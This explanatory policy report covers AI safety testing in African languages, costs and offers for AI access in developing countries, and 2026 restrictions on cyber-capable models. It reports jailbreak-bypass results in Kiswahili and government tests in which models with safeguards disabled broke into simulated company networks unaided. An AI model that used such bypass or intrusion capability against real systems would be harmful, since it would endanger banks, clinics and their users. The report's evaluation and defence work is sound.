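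In September 2026 Kenya was also working with Australia, Britain and other countries on a declaration about cooperation on AI safety, according to Capital FM's *Kenya to lead African AI safety initiative*. Child safety is a particular concern. A declaration could raise Kenya's standing, but Kenyan testers would gain more from an agreement that included access to AI models.

### How well safety carries over from English

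In the multilingual joint test, people judged 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable on average and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards were slightly weaker in most languages than in English, and every language came within about 10 to 15% of the English result. On privacy, however, both models gave fewer acceptable answers in English than in the strongest of the other languages.

The results for Kiswahili depended heavily on the model. The two models' scores differed by up to 31 percentage points in some categories, and in Kiswahili at least one of them responded acceptably to only about half of the attempts to bypass its safeguards. A Kenyan ministry therefore can't assume that one model is safe in Kiswahili because another was. Vij and colleagues caution that they mostly relied on a single run per language and few human judges. Both models are also old by the standards of late 2026.

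In *AfriGuard*, Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Oromo, Shona, Swahili, Twi, Wolof, Yoruba and isiZulu. For each language, they used an AI model to write about 250 scenarios set in a country where people speak it, each with two harmless and two harmful requests. Three native speakers per language labelled the requests, and reviewers corrected the machine translations. This gave roughly 1,000 prompts in each language, with English versions.

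Another AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, then scored a sample of 2,500 answers from each model tested. The table gives some of the scores, out of 100 and averaged over the ten African languages.

| Model | Safety, African languages | Safety, English | Language quality, African languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.7 | 98.8 | 86.2 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 82.7 | 87.8 | 69.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 68.5 | 87.5 | 46.8 |
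| AfriqueQwen3.5 9B | 55.1 | 77.4 | 46.3 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 36.0 | 78.0 | 16.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.2 | 76.0 | 8.4 |

The first two are proprietary models and the rest are open-weight. GPT-5.6 Luna lost only about two points outside English, while the small Llama model lost almost 44. AfriqueQwen, adapted for African languages, did better than the other small models but still lost 22 points. For a health ministry that wants to keep patients' notes on a local server, a small open-weight model would be the easiest to run, but it might also be the least safe in the patients' own language.

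The judge and the top-scoring model both came from OpenAI, which may have inflated that model's scores. Azime and colleagues had people check a sample of the scores, but the gap between English and African languages within each model is probably still more reliable than the ranking of the models. Vij and colleagues chose a judge from a separate model family to avoid this kind of bias.

Poor language skills can also make a model look safe. Azime and colleagues often found that a model had failed to help with a harmful request only because its answer was garbled or incomplete. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) reports the same problem in Hausa, where even a model with no safety training appeared to refuse nearly everything because it couldn't write the language fluently. A regulator that counted only refusals might approve such a model, and a later version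 with better Hausa could be much less safe. Testers therefore need to measure fluency and safety together.

Automated judges add another source of error. In the multilingual test, the judge model disagreed with people on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15.0% of the Telugu ones. Kiswahili was not among the six languages with disagreement above 5%. But in the later test of AI agents, automated judging was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, according to Adan and colleagues. An automated judge that works for one kind of test may fail on another, so someone who reads Kiswahili has to keep checking its judgments.

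Some remedies are cheap. Azime and colleagues trained a small filter that sorts safe requests from unsafe ones in African languages about as well as some models up to 30 times its size. A hospital could run a similar filter on modest equipment, but would still need to test it on its own patients' questions.

### Plans for an African institute

*Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* is the fullest plan for building this capacity in Africa. Segun, Adams and colleagues (2025) propose:

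- a policy approach based on human rights, with priority for the people AI is most likely to harm;
- an African AI safety institute;
- public education about AI;
- an early warning system for threats such as deepfakes and disinformation campaigns, with benchmarks in at least 25 African languages;
- an annual African Union forum on AI safety and security.

The institute would test AI models developed in Africa, study risks in the region and seek access to enough computing power to evaluate frontier models. The forum would, among other things, negotiate collectively with technology companies for better safeguards. Segun and colleagues want the forum's initial mandate to last at least ten years.

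A survey of evidence from late 2021 to late 2023 found activity on AI safety, accuracy or reliability in only 11 of 41 African countries. In August 2025, Segun and colleagues wrote that no African country hosted a dedicated AI safety institute. Adan and colleagues describe Kenya's body as one, so either Kenya has built it up since then or they use a looser definition.

The African Union's Continental AI Strategy supports parts of the plan. One of its 15 areas for action, on technical standards for safe and secure AI, calls for flexible rules for advanced systems, an annual conference on AI safety and security, and an expert group on AI's effects on peace and security. The African Union has since appointed the experts. But Segun and colleagues find little in the strategy on technical safety measures, and its success depends on member states turning its principles into policy. Capital FM's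 *Africa is racing to write AI rules, but who are they for?* reports that the strategy's first phase ends in December 2026 and a review is due in 2027. The review would be a good time to ask for a testing body with a budget.

The closest thing to the proposed institute is the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security, led jointly by the University of Cape Town and the Global Center on AI Governance, a research organisation. The Hub offers training and researches safety and security, and one of its main projects records AI's harms to women and girls, according to the Global Center on AI Governance's *Annual Report 2025/2026* (2026). It could train future testers, but it is a research programme with no regulatory powers.

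The same university also announced an African Compute Initiative, which will share advanced chips and cloud services with researchers at African universities, according to Digital Watch's *Toward Collective Action* (2026). If evaluators can book time on those chips, the initiative could provide the computing power that Kenya's institute lacks.

A wider group launched in New Delhi in February 2026. The Global South Network for Trustworthy AI has fifteen member organisations, including Digital Futures Lab in India, ITS Rio in Brazil and Masakhane's language hub. It planned five projects for its first year:

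- multilingual benchmarks;
- a classification of gender-related harms;
- guidelines for public purchasing;
- better evaluation methods, starting with effects on labour markets;
- tests of health information systems.

The benchmarks could help check whether companies keep the promises on multilingual testing that they made in New Delhi.

Governments have their own, older network, the Africa-Asia AI Policymaker Network. Officials from Ghana, India, Kenya, Rwanda, South Africa and Uganda formed it in Cape Town in 2022, and Indonesia joined later. Members compare national strategies, purchasing rules and ways of regulating AI, according to BMZ Digital.Global's *Intelligent technology meets smart politics*. A joint test would be a natural next step. For instance, Kenya could share what it learned from the Kiswahili exercise, and India could run the same prompts in Hindi.

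These efforts overlap. Balaraman Ravindran of the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, whose centre helped found the Global South Network, warned at the network's launch that several such networks were starting at once. They could easily compete for the same few specialists and donors. At another session that day, Thigo similarly told African governments to "stop competing."

Foreign governments pay for much of this work. Canada's development research centre and Britain's foreign ministry fund the African Hub, and Germany supports the policymakers' network. Britain also finances the drafting of Kenya's national AI policy, according to iAfrica's *Kenya Launches AI, Emerging Technologies Committee to Draft National Policy*. Nothing suggests that these donors dictate results, but an institute that relied on them could lose its staff when new models need testing if a new government in London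 or Ottawa cut the funding.

### One regional institute or many national ones

Orembo favours a regional institute under the African Union, because most of Africa's 54 countries probably could not build a sophisticated one of their own. Sharing would save most on engineers and computing power, since a single laboratory could use the same staff and machines for Ghana one week and Zambia the next. The saving on judging the answers would be much smaller, because a laboratory in Addis Ababa would still need Hausa speakers who know how a Nigerian nurse writes, and their equivalents in dozens of other languages.

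National teams could run simple tests without a laboratory. AISI reports that France's institute advises evaluators with limited resources to start with the decision the test should inform and to try a light test first. A Ghanaian regulator comparing two chatbots for schools might need only a few hundred questions in Twi and some teachers to mark the answers.

National regulators would also clearly have more legal authority than an African Union institute. They can ban a product or fine its seller if national law allows it, and governments can require testing in public contracts. An African Union institute would probably need a treaty to get similar powers, and ratification could be as slow as it has been for the Pan-African Parliament's protocol. The EU's AI Office represents a whole region in the testing network, alongside France's national institute, but the AI Act gives it legal powers,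 and the African Union has no equivalent law.

National laws could partly make up for this. Ghana's parliament, for example, could bar ministries from buying a medical model until the regional institute had tested it. The institute's findings would then have legal consequences in Ghana, and other countries could copy the rule without waiting for a treaty.

A regional institute would have the best chance of getting access to unreleased models. Developers prefer few testing partners, so they are far more likely to sign one agreement than 54, particularly for cyber-capable models that they release only to selected users. In return, the institute could give them careful test results in languages their own staff don't speak. But if a developer ended its agreement, or the host government interfered with the institute, every country that relied on the institute would lose access at the same time.

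For models already on the market, this risk is smaller, and having several testers helps because they can check one another's results. Each needs only an account or a copy of the weights. The most practical arrangement is therefore probably a regional laboratory for unreleased models and expensive tests, with national teams for language testing and national regulators for enforcement. The laboratory could start with a few willing countries instead of all 55 members of the African Union.

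Kenya's fraud and phishing tasks would make a good first project because Kenyan staff have already written them and these crimes matter to any country where people bank by phone. If Kenyan engineers ran the tasks on a current model with shared African compute and published the results themselves, they would take over the part of the work that other institutes have so far done for them.

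## What access to AI's benefits means

Even if tests in Kiswahili show that a model is safe enough for a health ministry to use, the ministry must still be able to pay for it, connect its clinics to it and benefit from its answers. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) defines benefit sharing as efforts to support and speed up international access to AI's economic or social benefits. The report, written for the Centre for the Governance of AI, covers three things a country could receive: resources for developing AI, access to finished models, and a share of the profits.

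### Chips, models or money

Resources for developing AI include compute, skilled people, data and knowledge of training methods. States could pool computing power, much as European states share the particle physics laboratory CERN, or a donor could pay a Ghanaian developer's cloud bills. This form of access suits people who want technological self-determination, because a country can use the resources to build models for its own languages and needs. But each resource is of little use without the others. A university with new chips and no engineers can't train a model. Skilled people may also move abroad, and in 2022 reportedly only a fifth of the AI researchers who trained in India stayed there. *Financing the AI Triad* (Velasco, Adan and colleagues, 2026) offers a framework for financing compute, data and algorithms in local AI ecosystems.

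Sharing access means letting people use a model through an app or an API, or download its weights. Governments can subsidise access, and companies can charge less in poorer countries. The usual motive is faster growth and better public services, since the recipient gets a working model without paying for the research. Companies also want new customers, and their home governments want those customers to choose these companies over a rival power's. Users still need electricity, a device and an internet connection.

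In January 2025 a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month everywhere. Dennis and colleagues calculated that this was at least 20% of average income in low-income countries, and noted that no leading developer had adopted sliding-scale prices. OpenAI's later $5-a-month plan would cost about 5% of an annual income of $1,145, then the upper limit for a low-income country.

API prices have changed less. In early 2025, sending a million tokens to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and getting a million back cost $18, about 17% of monthly output per person in Ethiopia. In November 2026, the same quantities cost $18 with Gemini 4 Neon. The newer model is far more capable, but a developer in Addis Ababa who wants a model close to the frontier pays as much as before.

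A share of the profits is the most flexible form, because a government can spend cash on power lines or teachers as well as AI. It could also help people who lose work to AI and never use a model themselves. Under one proposal, the Windfall Clause, companies would promise in advance to give away part of any profits above a very high threshold. Governments could also tax AI profits to pay for more foreign aid, or a public fund could buy shares in AI companies and distribute the dividends internationally.

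These promises need to be legally binding before the profits arrive, while shareholders have less to lose. OpenAI originally capped its investors' returns, with the excess going to its non-profit parent, but it dropped the cap when it restructured in 2025. Governments don't have a much better record. In 2023 only five of 31 OECD donors exceeded the UN's aid target of 0.7% of national income.

States that host frontier developers may also use any of the three forms to win diplomatic support or to encourage other countries to accept safety rules. These motives can conflict with those of the recipients. A government that shares AI to gain influence may be content for the recipient to become dependent, even though the recipient may have wanted help to avoid dependence.

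Dennis and colleagues also consider whether markets will spread the benefits without special effort. According to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*, middle-income countries accounted for half of ChatGPT's traffic within six months of its launch. But by April 2025, nearly 25% of internet users in high-income countries had adopted ChatGPT, compared with 4.7% in lower-middle-income countries and 0.7% in low-income ones. The gap across whole populations is even wider, because a smaller share of people in poor countries are online. Companies have much weaker reasons to reach a village in Malawi than to seek customers in Nairobi.

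### A model in a clinic without power

Suppose a rural clinic gets free use of an excellent medical model. The nurse may still get nothing from it if the power fails, the connection drops, or the model misunderstands the patient's language. Even a correct diagnosis does little good if the clinic doesn't have the medicine to treat it.

According to the World Bank, 32% of rural schools in Sub-Saharan Africa had no regular electricity in 2024, and 68% had no consistent internet access. Across the region, 89% of ten-year-olds could not read and understand a simple text, so most of them could not use a text-based tutor even if it were free.

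Free software does not guarantee access to AI's benefits. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026) examines what an AI system would need to qualify for a certificate that the Digital Public Goods Alliance gives to open software and data. No AI system has received one so far. Tshilidzi Marwala, rector of the United Nations University, points out in a foreword that "open" describes a system's licence, while "public good" describes who benefits from it. A hospital in Lilongwe may be legally allowed to run an open model but lack the chips and staff to do so.

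A model can also work badly in a clinic that has everything needed to run it. The World Bank describes a medical tool in Nigeria that recommended too many laboratory tests because it was trained on data from rich countries. Another tool, which screens for an eye complication of diabetes, rejected more than 20% of nurses' images because the lighting in their clinics differed from that in its training data. Adding lamps might solve the lighting problem, but correcting the excessive testing requires local data and doctors who notice the mistake. Without them, a free model could raise a hospital's costs.

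The World Bank uses the term "small AI" for tools that do one narrow job and may run offline on a phone or answer through text messages and voice calls, which removes some of the barriers to access. For example, the Nuru app works offline and was better than agricultural advisers at diagnosing diseased leaves. But a diagnosis helps a farmer only if a treatment exists and the local shop sells it.

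### Results from clinics, classrooms and farms

Penda Health, which runs 16 clinics in Nairobi, has tested a tool built on a general-purpose model. The tool, AI Consult, checks the notes a clinician makes during a visit and warns of possible mistakes. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) compares 39,849 patient visits to clinicians with and without the tool. Independent doctors who reviewed the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with the tool.

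The study found no statistically significant difference in how patients said they felt afterwards. OpenAI supplied the model and helped conduct the research, so it had an interest in a good result. Penda already had electronic records and years of experience with decision-support software, so a rural clinic with paper files probably couldn't expect the same improvement just from opening an account.

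The World Bank collected results from many other projects, though some of the underlying trials date from 2024 or earlier:

- In Ghana, pupils used a maths tutor called Rori by text message for two half-hour sessions a week. Over eight months they gained nearly a full extra year of learning, at about $5 per pupil.
- In Bangladesh, AI analysis of eye images let clinics screen nearly 40% more patients a day for a complication of diabetes.
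- In the Indian state of Telangana, AI weather forecasts led some small farmers to raise their spending by as much as a third. Others made net savings of up to $560 each.
- In Kenya, a business adviser on WhatsApp helped only owners whose businesses were already doing well.

These results measure different things. More eye screenings help patients only if they then get treatment. The $560 is the most that farmers saved, not the average. The Kenyan result gives the least reason to hope that AI will close gaps by itself, since everyone had the same adviser but only the stronger owners could choose and apply good advice.

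Much of this evidence concerns specialised systems rather than frontier models. Weather forecasting and image screening mostly use such systems, which a country can keep using even if it loses access to the latest chatbot. This weakens the argument that a country needs access to frontier models for every benefit, though they are likely to matter more for open-ended work such as advising clinicians or writing software.

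National benefits are harder to measure than the results of a trial. The World Bank finds little definitive evidence that AI has raised economic growth or improved public services at scale. It estimates that AI could assist workers in 16.2% of jobs in low- and middle-income countries. The National (2026) reported the estimate as a possible 16.2% rise in productivity, which is a much stronger claim.

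In the World Bank's most optimistic scenario, AI raises potential growth in developing economies from 4.1% to 4.9% a year during the 2020s, and in advanced economies from 1.2% to 3.6%. Developing countries would become richer but catch up with advanced economies more slowly. Some workers are also losing out. One large freelance platform reported that jobs outsourced to developing countries fell by 39% in 2025, although other studies of outsourcing find no effect or an increase.

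Rethink Priorities' *What do increasing AI capabilities mean for global health and development* raises the concern that the shortages AI is most likely to ease may not be the ones that hold development back, and that AI's effects on trade and institutions could outweigh the gains. For example, a country that gets better medical advice from AI would still need industries that employ people.

### One million queries a month

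Suppose a ministry runs a text service in which nurses ask one million questions a month. Each question, with instructions and notes, takes 1,000 tokens, and each answer takes 300. The ministry could send the questions to Gemini 4 Neon, rent chips to run an open-weight model, or buy the hardware.

At Neon's prices of $3 per million tokens in and $15 per million out, the questions cost $3,000 and the answers $4,500. The other figures are illustrative assumptions, not quotes from suppliers:

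- The open-weight model has about 30 billion weights, and two chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each can handle the busiest hours.
- Rented chips cost $3 each an hour and run for all 730 hours of an average month.
- The ministry's own hardware consists of two servers, one of them a spare, each with two chips. They cost $80,000 apiece and last four years.
- Repairs, backup power and the server's connection cost 10% of the purchase price each year. The servers and their cooling use 4 kilowatts, at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour.
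- An engineer costs $3,000 a month. The commercial model takes half of one engineer's time, the rented chips take one engineer, and the ministry's own servers take two.

| Monthly cost | Gemini 4 Neon | Open-weight model, rented chips | Open-weight model, own hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model use or chips | $7,500 | $4,380 | $3,333 |
| Repairs, backup power and connection | included | included | $1,333 |
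| Electricity | included | included | $584 |
| Engineers | $1,500 | $3,000 | $6,000 |
| Total | $9,000 | $7,380 | $11,250 |
| Cost per question | 0.90 cents | 0.74 cents | 1.13 cents |

The totals are so close that a small change in the assumptions could reverse their order. At 100,000 questions a month, Neon would cost $2,250, including the engineer, while the ministry's own servers would cost almost as much as before. At two million questions, the ministry would need twice as many chips, and its servers would cost about the same as Neon, roughly $16,500 a month. A small country therefore has less reason to buy servers than a large one, unless it has records that must not leave its territory.

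Long answers change the result more. Many models write out their reasoning before they reply, and companies usually charge for that text. Another 1,000 tokens per question would raise the total for Neon to $24,000, though the open-weight model would also need more chips to do the same work. Models also tend to split African languages into more tokens than English. If that doubled the number of tokens in both questions and answers, the charge for Neon would rise from $7,500 to $15,000.

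The models in the example also differ in quality. In tests by Azime and colleagues, an open-weight model of about this size was much worse at writing African languages than one of Google's older commercial models. Saving $1,620 a month wouldn't be worthwhile if nurses couldn't use many of the answers.

A much larger open-weight model might do better, but one the size of the 658-gigabyte Kimi model would need about eight chips with more memory. Even at the same hourly price per chip, these would cost $17,520 a month, not including a spare server. The ministry could instead pay a company that keeps its chips busy by hosting such a model for many customers.

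These totals exclude the cost of getting the answers to nurses. If the questions came from 2,000 clinics and each needed a $30 monthly internet connection, the connections would cost $60,000 a month, several times as much as any of the three options. The ministry would also have to pay for training and for doctors to check a sample of the answers. A donor who offered only free use of a model would therefore cover one of the smaller costs.

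### What is on offer, and who pays

The main offers available to developing countries leave them with different bills and different kinds of dependence.

| Offer | What a country gets | Who pays | What it then depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN capacity fund | Proposed support for skills and compute | No named donors yet | Donors' willingness to keep giving |
| American export packages | Chips, cloud services, models and applications | The buyer, sometimes with American loans or guarantees | Suppliers under one country's export rules |
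| Chinese open-weight models | Weights to download and adapt | The developer pays for training, the user for running the model | Chips, and developers' willingness to publish new versions |
| Chinese cooperation programmes | Training, infrastructure and products | China or the recipient, depending on the project | Chinese equipment and technical support |
| India's subsidised chips | Cheap computing for Indian users | Indian taxpayers and the users | Foreign chips and India's own budget |

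The UN offer would suit the poorest countries best, because they would not have to repay a grant. But the World Bank puts the largest American AI companies' expected infrastructure spending in 2026 at more than $750 billion, and the full $3 billion that Guterres proposed would equal only 0.4% of that. Earlier donor programmes were smaller. Dennis and colleagues list a $100 million effort for Africa, which Britain, Canada, the United States and the Gates Foundation announced with African partners in 2023, and a $100 million pledge through an American-led partnership in 2024.

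*From Divide to Delivery*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund should make AI infrastructure a core part of what they finance. This could raise far more money than voluntary donations. But if the money came as ordinary loans, countries would still be repaying them after the chips in their data centres had become obsolete.

The American government set up its AI export programme by executive order in July 2025. Groups of companies propose packages that combine hardware, data systems, models, security and applications, and federal agencies can help finance the approved ones. A ministry that buys a package gets parts that work together and a single group of suppliers to contact about problems, but any one part becomes harder to replace. Before this programme, the United States provided very little export finance for AI. The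 Export-Import Bank authorised nearly $8 million between January 2020 and September 2023.

Chinese open-weight models usually carry no licence fee. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) presents such releases as benefit sharing that spreads power beyond a few companies and countries. Z.AI (also known as Zhipu), one of the two organisations behind the framework, is a Chinese developer of such models and so has a commercial interest in that view. A ministry that relies on an open-weight model has no right to the next version, and its copy gradually falls behind newer models.

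Separately, the Chinese government's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 includes support for AI infrastructure in low- and middle-income countries and access to AI products and services. This could help a country that has a free model but lacks the infrastructure to run it. The country would then depend on a Chinese supplier much as it might otherwise depend on an American one.

India mainly subsidises its own users. By late 2025 its national AI mission offered them more than 38,000 chips at about 65 rupees (roughly 75 US cents) per chip per hour. At that price, the two rented chips in the example would cost about $1,100 a month instead of $4,380. A Kenyan ministry can't simply join the scheme, but it could copy it by renting existing chips in bulk and reselling the time below cost.

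India also offers a public translation service, Bhashini. It handles more than 300 million translations a month in 35 languages, according to The National's *How emerging economies are changing the AI race* (2026). A pensioner in Odisha can use it to file a complaint in Odia instead of struggling through a form in Hindi.

Some governments pay indirectly by giving up tax revenue. The World Bank describes a tax holiday until 2047 for foreign cloud providers and data centre operators. It warns that countries could undercut one another with such offers, while companies keep much of the gain and the public carries the financial risk. The host country may get a data centre but no cheaper computing for its hospitals, unless the agreement reserves some for them.

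### Building an industry or adopting other people's AI

Grigorian (2026), of the Center for Global Development, a research institute in Washington, argues in *Developing Countries Can’t Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race* that governments with high public debt have little room for costly AI industrial policies. He adds that they often measure the full budget cost of these policies poorly. In his view, a better opportunity is to adopt existing AI, which requires better governance and conditions that let businesses use the technology productively.

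Supporters of domestic industry worry about who will get the profits and skills. *Developmental AI (with Gilberto Garcia)* (Sahay, 2026) describes the danger that Mexico will become an "AI maquiladora", after the factories near the American border that assemble goods for foreign companies. Mexico's government wants public supercomputers, investment in chip design, and data centres that fit its clean energy plans. If it succeeds, Mexican engineers could learn to design parts of an AI system as well as host the machines.

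Cornell Policy Review's *Artificial Intelligence as Economic Infrastructure* argues that governments relying on foreign clouds pay for them every month, which leaves less money for building skills at home. A country that supplies cheap data and buys back finished decision systems may also learn little from either activity. TechCentral's column *South Africa can still catch the AI wave* recommends that the country own some computing power and train its own specialists. It argues that even a modest open-source capability would protect the country against a single supplier's prices.

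A national AI model can be expensive insurance against dependence on foreign ones. ICTworks' *Sovereign AI* points out that the most vocal advocate of national models is Jensen Huang, whose company, Nvidia, sells the chips they need. A government that builds its own model to avoid relying on an American one could therefore become more dependent on an American chip maker. Huang's commercial interest doesn't invalidate the argument for domestic models, but finance ministries should get independent cost estimates.

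The World Bank also objects that if every country duplicates the same infrastructure, each loses the savings of a shared market, and small countries lose the most. It recommends that countries first adopt existing tools, then adapt them, and try to advance the technology only when they have the means. Adaptation is the most important step for most countries. Latin America's Latam-GPT and Southeast Asia's SEA-LION are regional attempts at adaptation, and they sometimes handle local languages better than the largest global models.

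Developers can also build a model from scratch without working at the frontier. In Africa, Lelapa AI trained its InkubaLM model directly in five African languages. Malaysia launched its first locally designed advanced chip in 2025, after decades of assembling and manufacturing chips for others. These cases suggest that countries can build skills in steps, though neither is evidence that a low-income country could reach the frontier.

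Others think that adoption can come too soon. *Nevarnosti prezgodnje avtomatizacije*, a commentary in the Slovenian newspaper *Delo*, warns of "premature automation" in countries with paper records, fragmented payment systems and few jobs for displaced workers. Such countries could end up exporting raw data and importing algorithms. The warning applies more to automating a tax office than to giving a farmer a weather forecast. The better governance and business environment that Grigorian sets as conditions for adoption would also reduce the danger.

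Proenca (2026), in *How to accelerate catch-up growth after transformative AI*, considers a more distant possibility, in which AI-driven machines do most productive work. Poor countries would then need to own many of these machines. Proenca thinks governments should help local firms invest in them, and is sceptical of relying on shares in frontier AI companies. On this view, a Kenyan factory that buys foreign robots is both adopting AI and building domestic industry.

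Much of the disagreement therefore depends on what a government means by building. Training a frontier model would waste Malawi's scarce money, but collecting Chichewa medical data and employing people who can adapt a model would improve almost any tool the country later bought. India has enough users and engineers to attempt much more. DT Next's *Two speed AI* suggests that developing countries share the cost through joint projects, since many have similar diseases and climate risks. The World Bank similarly favours combining open models with regional computing power.

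A country that mainly adopts AI can also make itself less dependent on any one supplier. The World Bank recommends buying from several countries and using parts that can be swapped, as India and Brazil did with national payment systems that many banks and apps can join. The ministry in the example could keep its own test questions and patient records in a standard format, and check every few months that a rented open-weight model could replace Neon. That would cost far less than building a national model, and it would give nurses a backup if a foreign government or company cut off access to Neon.

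## Security reasons for restricting access, tested on the cases of 2026

In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its two newest models, and Anthropic switched the models off for every customer. The government apparently feared that someone could use them in cyberattacks. Two months earlier, Anthropic had withheld another model from the public for the same reason.

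The argument for restrictions like these has four premises:

1. Some AI models give serious help to attackers.
2. The more people can use such a model, the more misuse there will be.
3. Restricting access lowers misuse, because attackers can't easily get the same help elsewhere.
4. The harm avoided is greater than the loss to the people shut out.

The premises can be true of one group of users but not another. A company might be right to keep a model from the general public but wrong to keep it from a Kenyan bank's security team.

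Most of the disputes of 2026 concerned cyberattacks. A model that finds a flaw in a bank's software is useful to both the bank and a thief. The case for restricting access is stronger for biological weapons, because a hospital can treat its patients without a model that can design a pathogen.

### What the models could do by December

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, attack a simulated company network with strong protections and no deliberately planted way in. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took about 15 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

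The test was easier than a real attack because AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, nobody was watching the network for intruders, and a setup error gave the models better access to internal systems than intended. AISI also didn't measure how much the models would help a human attacker, which is what the first premise is about. Even so, a model that can do most of the work alone would presumably be a great help to a criminal with limited skills.

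Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British company networks by themselves, given the security practices his agency commonly finds. The same is probably true in poorer countries, where companies often have less to spend on security. Haigh warned, however, against reading the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation.

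The evidence that wider access increases misuse is weaker. Prime Minister Andy Burnham said in early December that Britain had seen more cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months, according to LBC's *UK public transport network 'at risk'*. He has blamed AI for part of a recent increase. But his figures don't show which models the attackers used, or whether they used ordinary accounts or downloaded models. Closing accounts doesn't stop an attacker who runs a downloaded model.

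### Who received Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Instead, selected organisations would use it to find and fix flaws in important software, under a programme described in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The eleven launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, were all American. More than 40 other organisations got access, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use.

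Independent tests supported Anthropic's claim that its model was powerful, though the company had a commercial interest in making that claim. AISI found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours.

Even rich countries had trouble getting access. The Next Web reports that no European government had access to the model when euro-area finance ministers met to discuss it, and that the White House spent weeks blocking a plan to give access to about 70 more organisations. On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, as it announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

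Business Standard's *India gets access to Anthropic's powerful AI cyber security model Mythos* relays the Financial Times's list of the new countries: Australia, Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland. India is the only developing country among them. The list may be incomplete, so an African or Latin American organisation could have joined without publicity. However, these 14 countries plus the United States and Britain make 16, which would already fit Anthropic's "more than 15".

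India's government pressed for access. In April the finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, called the threat to banks unprecedented, and officials were talking to Anthropic about using the model, according to ThePrint. By June several government agencies, including the national computer emergency team, were understood to have access, according to The Indian Express' *Project Glasswing* (2026). Few other developing countries could expect the same attention from Anthropic, which wants customers in India.

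In South Africa, TechCentral reported in April that Capitec, the country's largest retail bank by number of customers, had also applied for early access and was in direct talks with Anthropic. Capitec does not appear to have announced the result. Its chief executive, Graham Lee, praised Anthropic for giving defenders a head start. Standard Bank, which employs more than 350 security staff, also supported a limited release, although it was following Mythos through public information and its technology partners.

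South African officials had one other source of information, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial rules for the G20 economies. In May Anthropic was preparing to brief the board on weaknesses Mythos had found in the financial system. TechCentral points out that the governor of South Africa's central bank sits on the board. Kenya has no seat on it, despite its heavy use of mobile money.

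Anthropic's way of choosing partners made African members unlikely. The company looked for organisations where a successful attack on their software would be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This is a sensible way to prevent the most harm with a limited number of partners. But Rwanda has only about 14 million people, so an attack on even its largest bank would affect far fewer.

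Countries outside the programme still benefit when its members repair software that everyone uses. Mythos Preview found flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and by June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. A clinic in Malawi, for example, gets the repairs when it updates its computers. SWIFT, the network banks use for international payments, joined in June, which should help African banks that send money through it.

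Repairs to shared software don't protect systems that a company or ministry wrote for itself. FinDev Gateway (2026) warns that it is unclear whether the protection will reach the microfinance lenders, mobile-money operators and community banks that hold poor people's savings in developing countries.

Anthropic opened a broader route in October by letting security professionals apply for three levels of access to its strongest models. Its announcement mentions no countries, so the number of African teams that qualify is unknown. Price may also keep some out. After the free credits, Mythos Preview was to cost $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, more than eight times the price of Gemini 4 Neon.

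### Attacked without the tool

In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 already had similar cyberattack capability, according to AISI findings reported in The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Keeping Mythos Preview private could therefore delay attackers, but not keep the capability from them for long.

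A delay helps defenders who use the head start well. Lee told TechCentral that the time banks had to install a patch before attackers exploited the flaw had fallen from months to weeks and was still shrinking. A published patch can also show attackers where the flaw was, which endangers anyone slow to install it. The head start may therefore temporarily increase the risk to a small bank if its suppliers publish thousands of patches faster than its staff can install them.

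Suppose a mobile-money operator in Uganda runs software that its own engineers wrote. They could find and fix the worst flaws in three months with a model like Mythos, but would need twelve without one. Suppose too that a restricted release keeps attackers from getting a comparable model for six months. With these invented numbers, the engineers would finish before attackers get such a model only if they have access to one themselves, so the restriction mostly benefits defenders with access.

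| Release of the model | How attackers get a comparable model | Months the operator is exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Open to everyone at once | They use it from the first day | 3 |
| Restricted, with the operator included | Any source, after six months | 0 |
| Restricted, with the operator excluded | Someone publishes an open-weight model after six months | Up to 3 |
| Restricted, with the operator excluded | A hostile state or criminal group gets a private one after six months | 6 |

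Restricting access doesn't harm an excluded operator if attackers have to wait for an open-weight model, because the operator can download it on the same day. Exclusion is worse for the operator than an open release when attackers have a source it can't use, such as a state's own model or a stolen copy. The operator is safest inside the programme, so the main security argument against admitting it is the risk of a leak.

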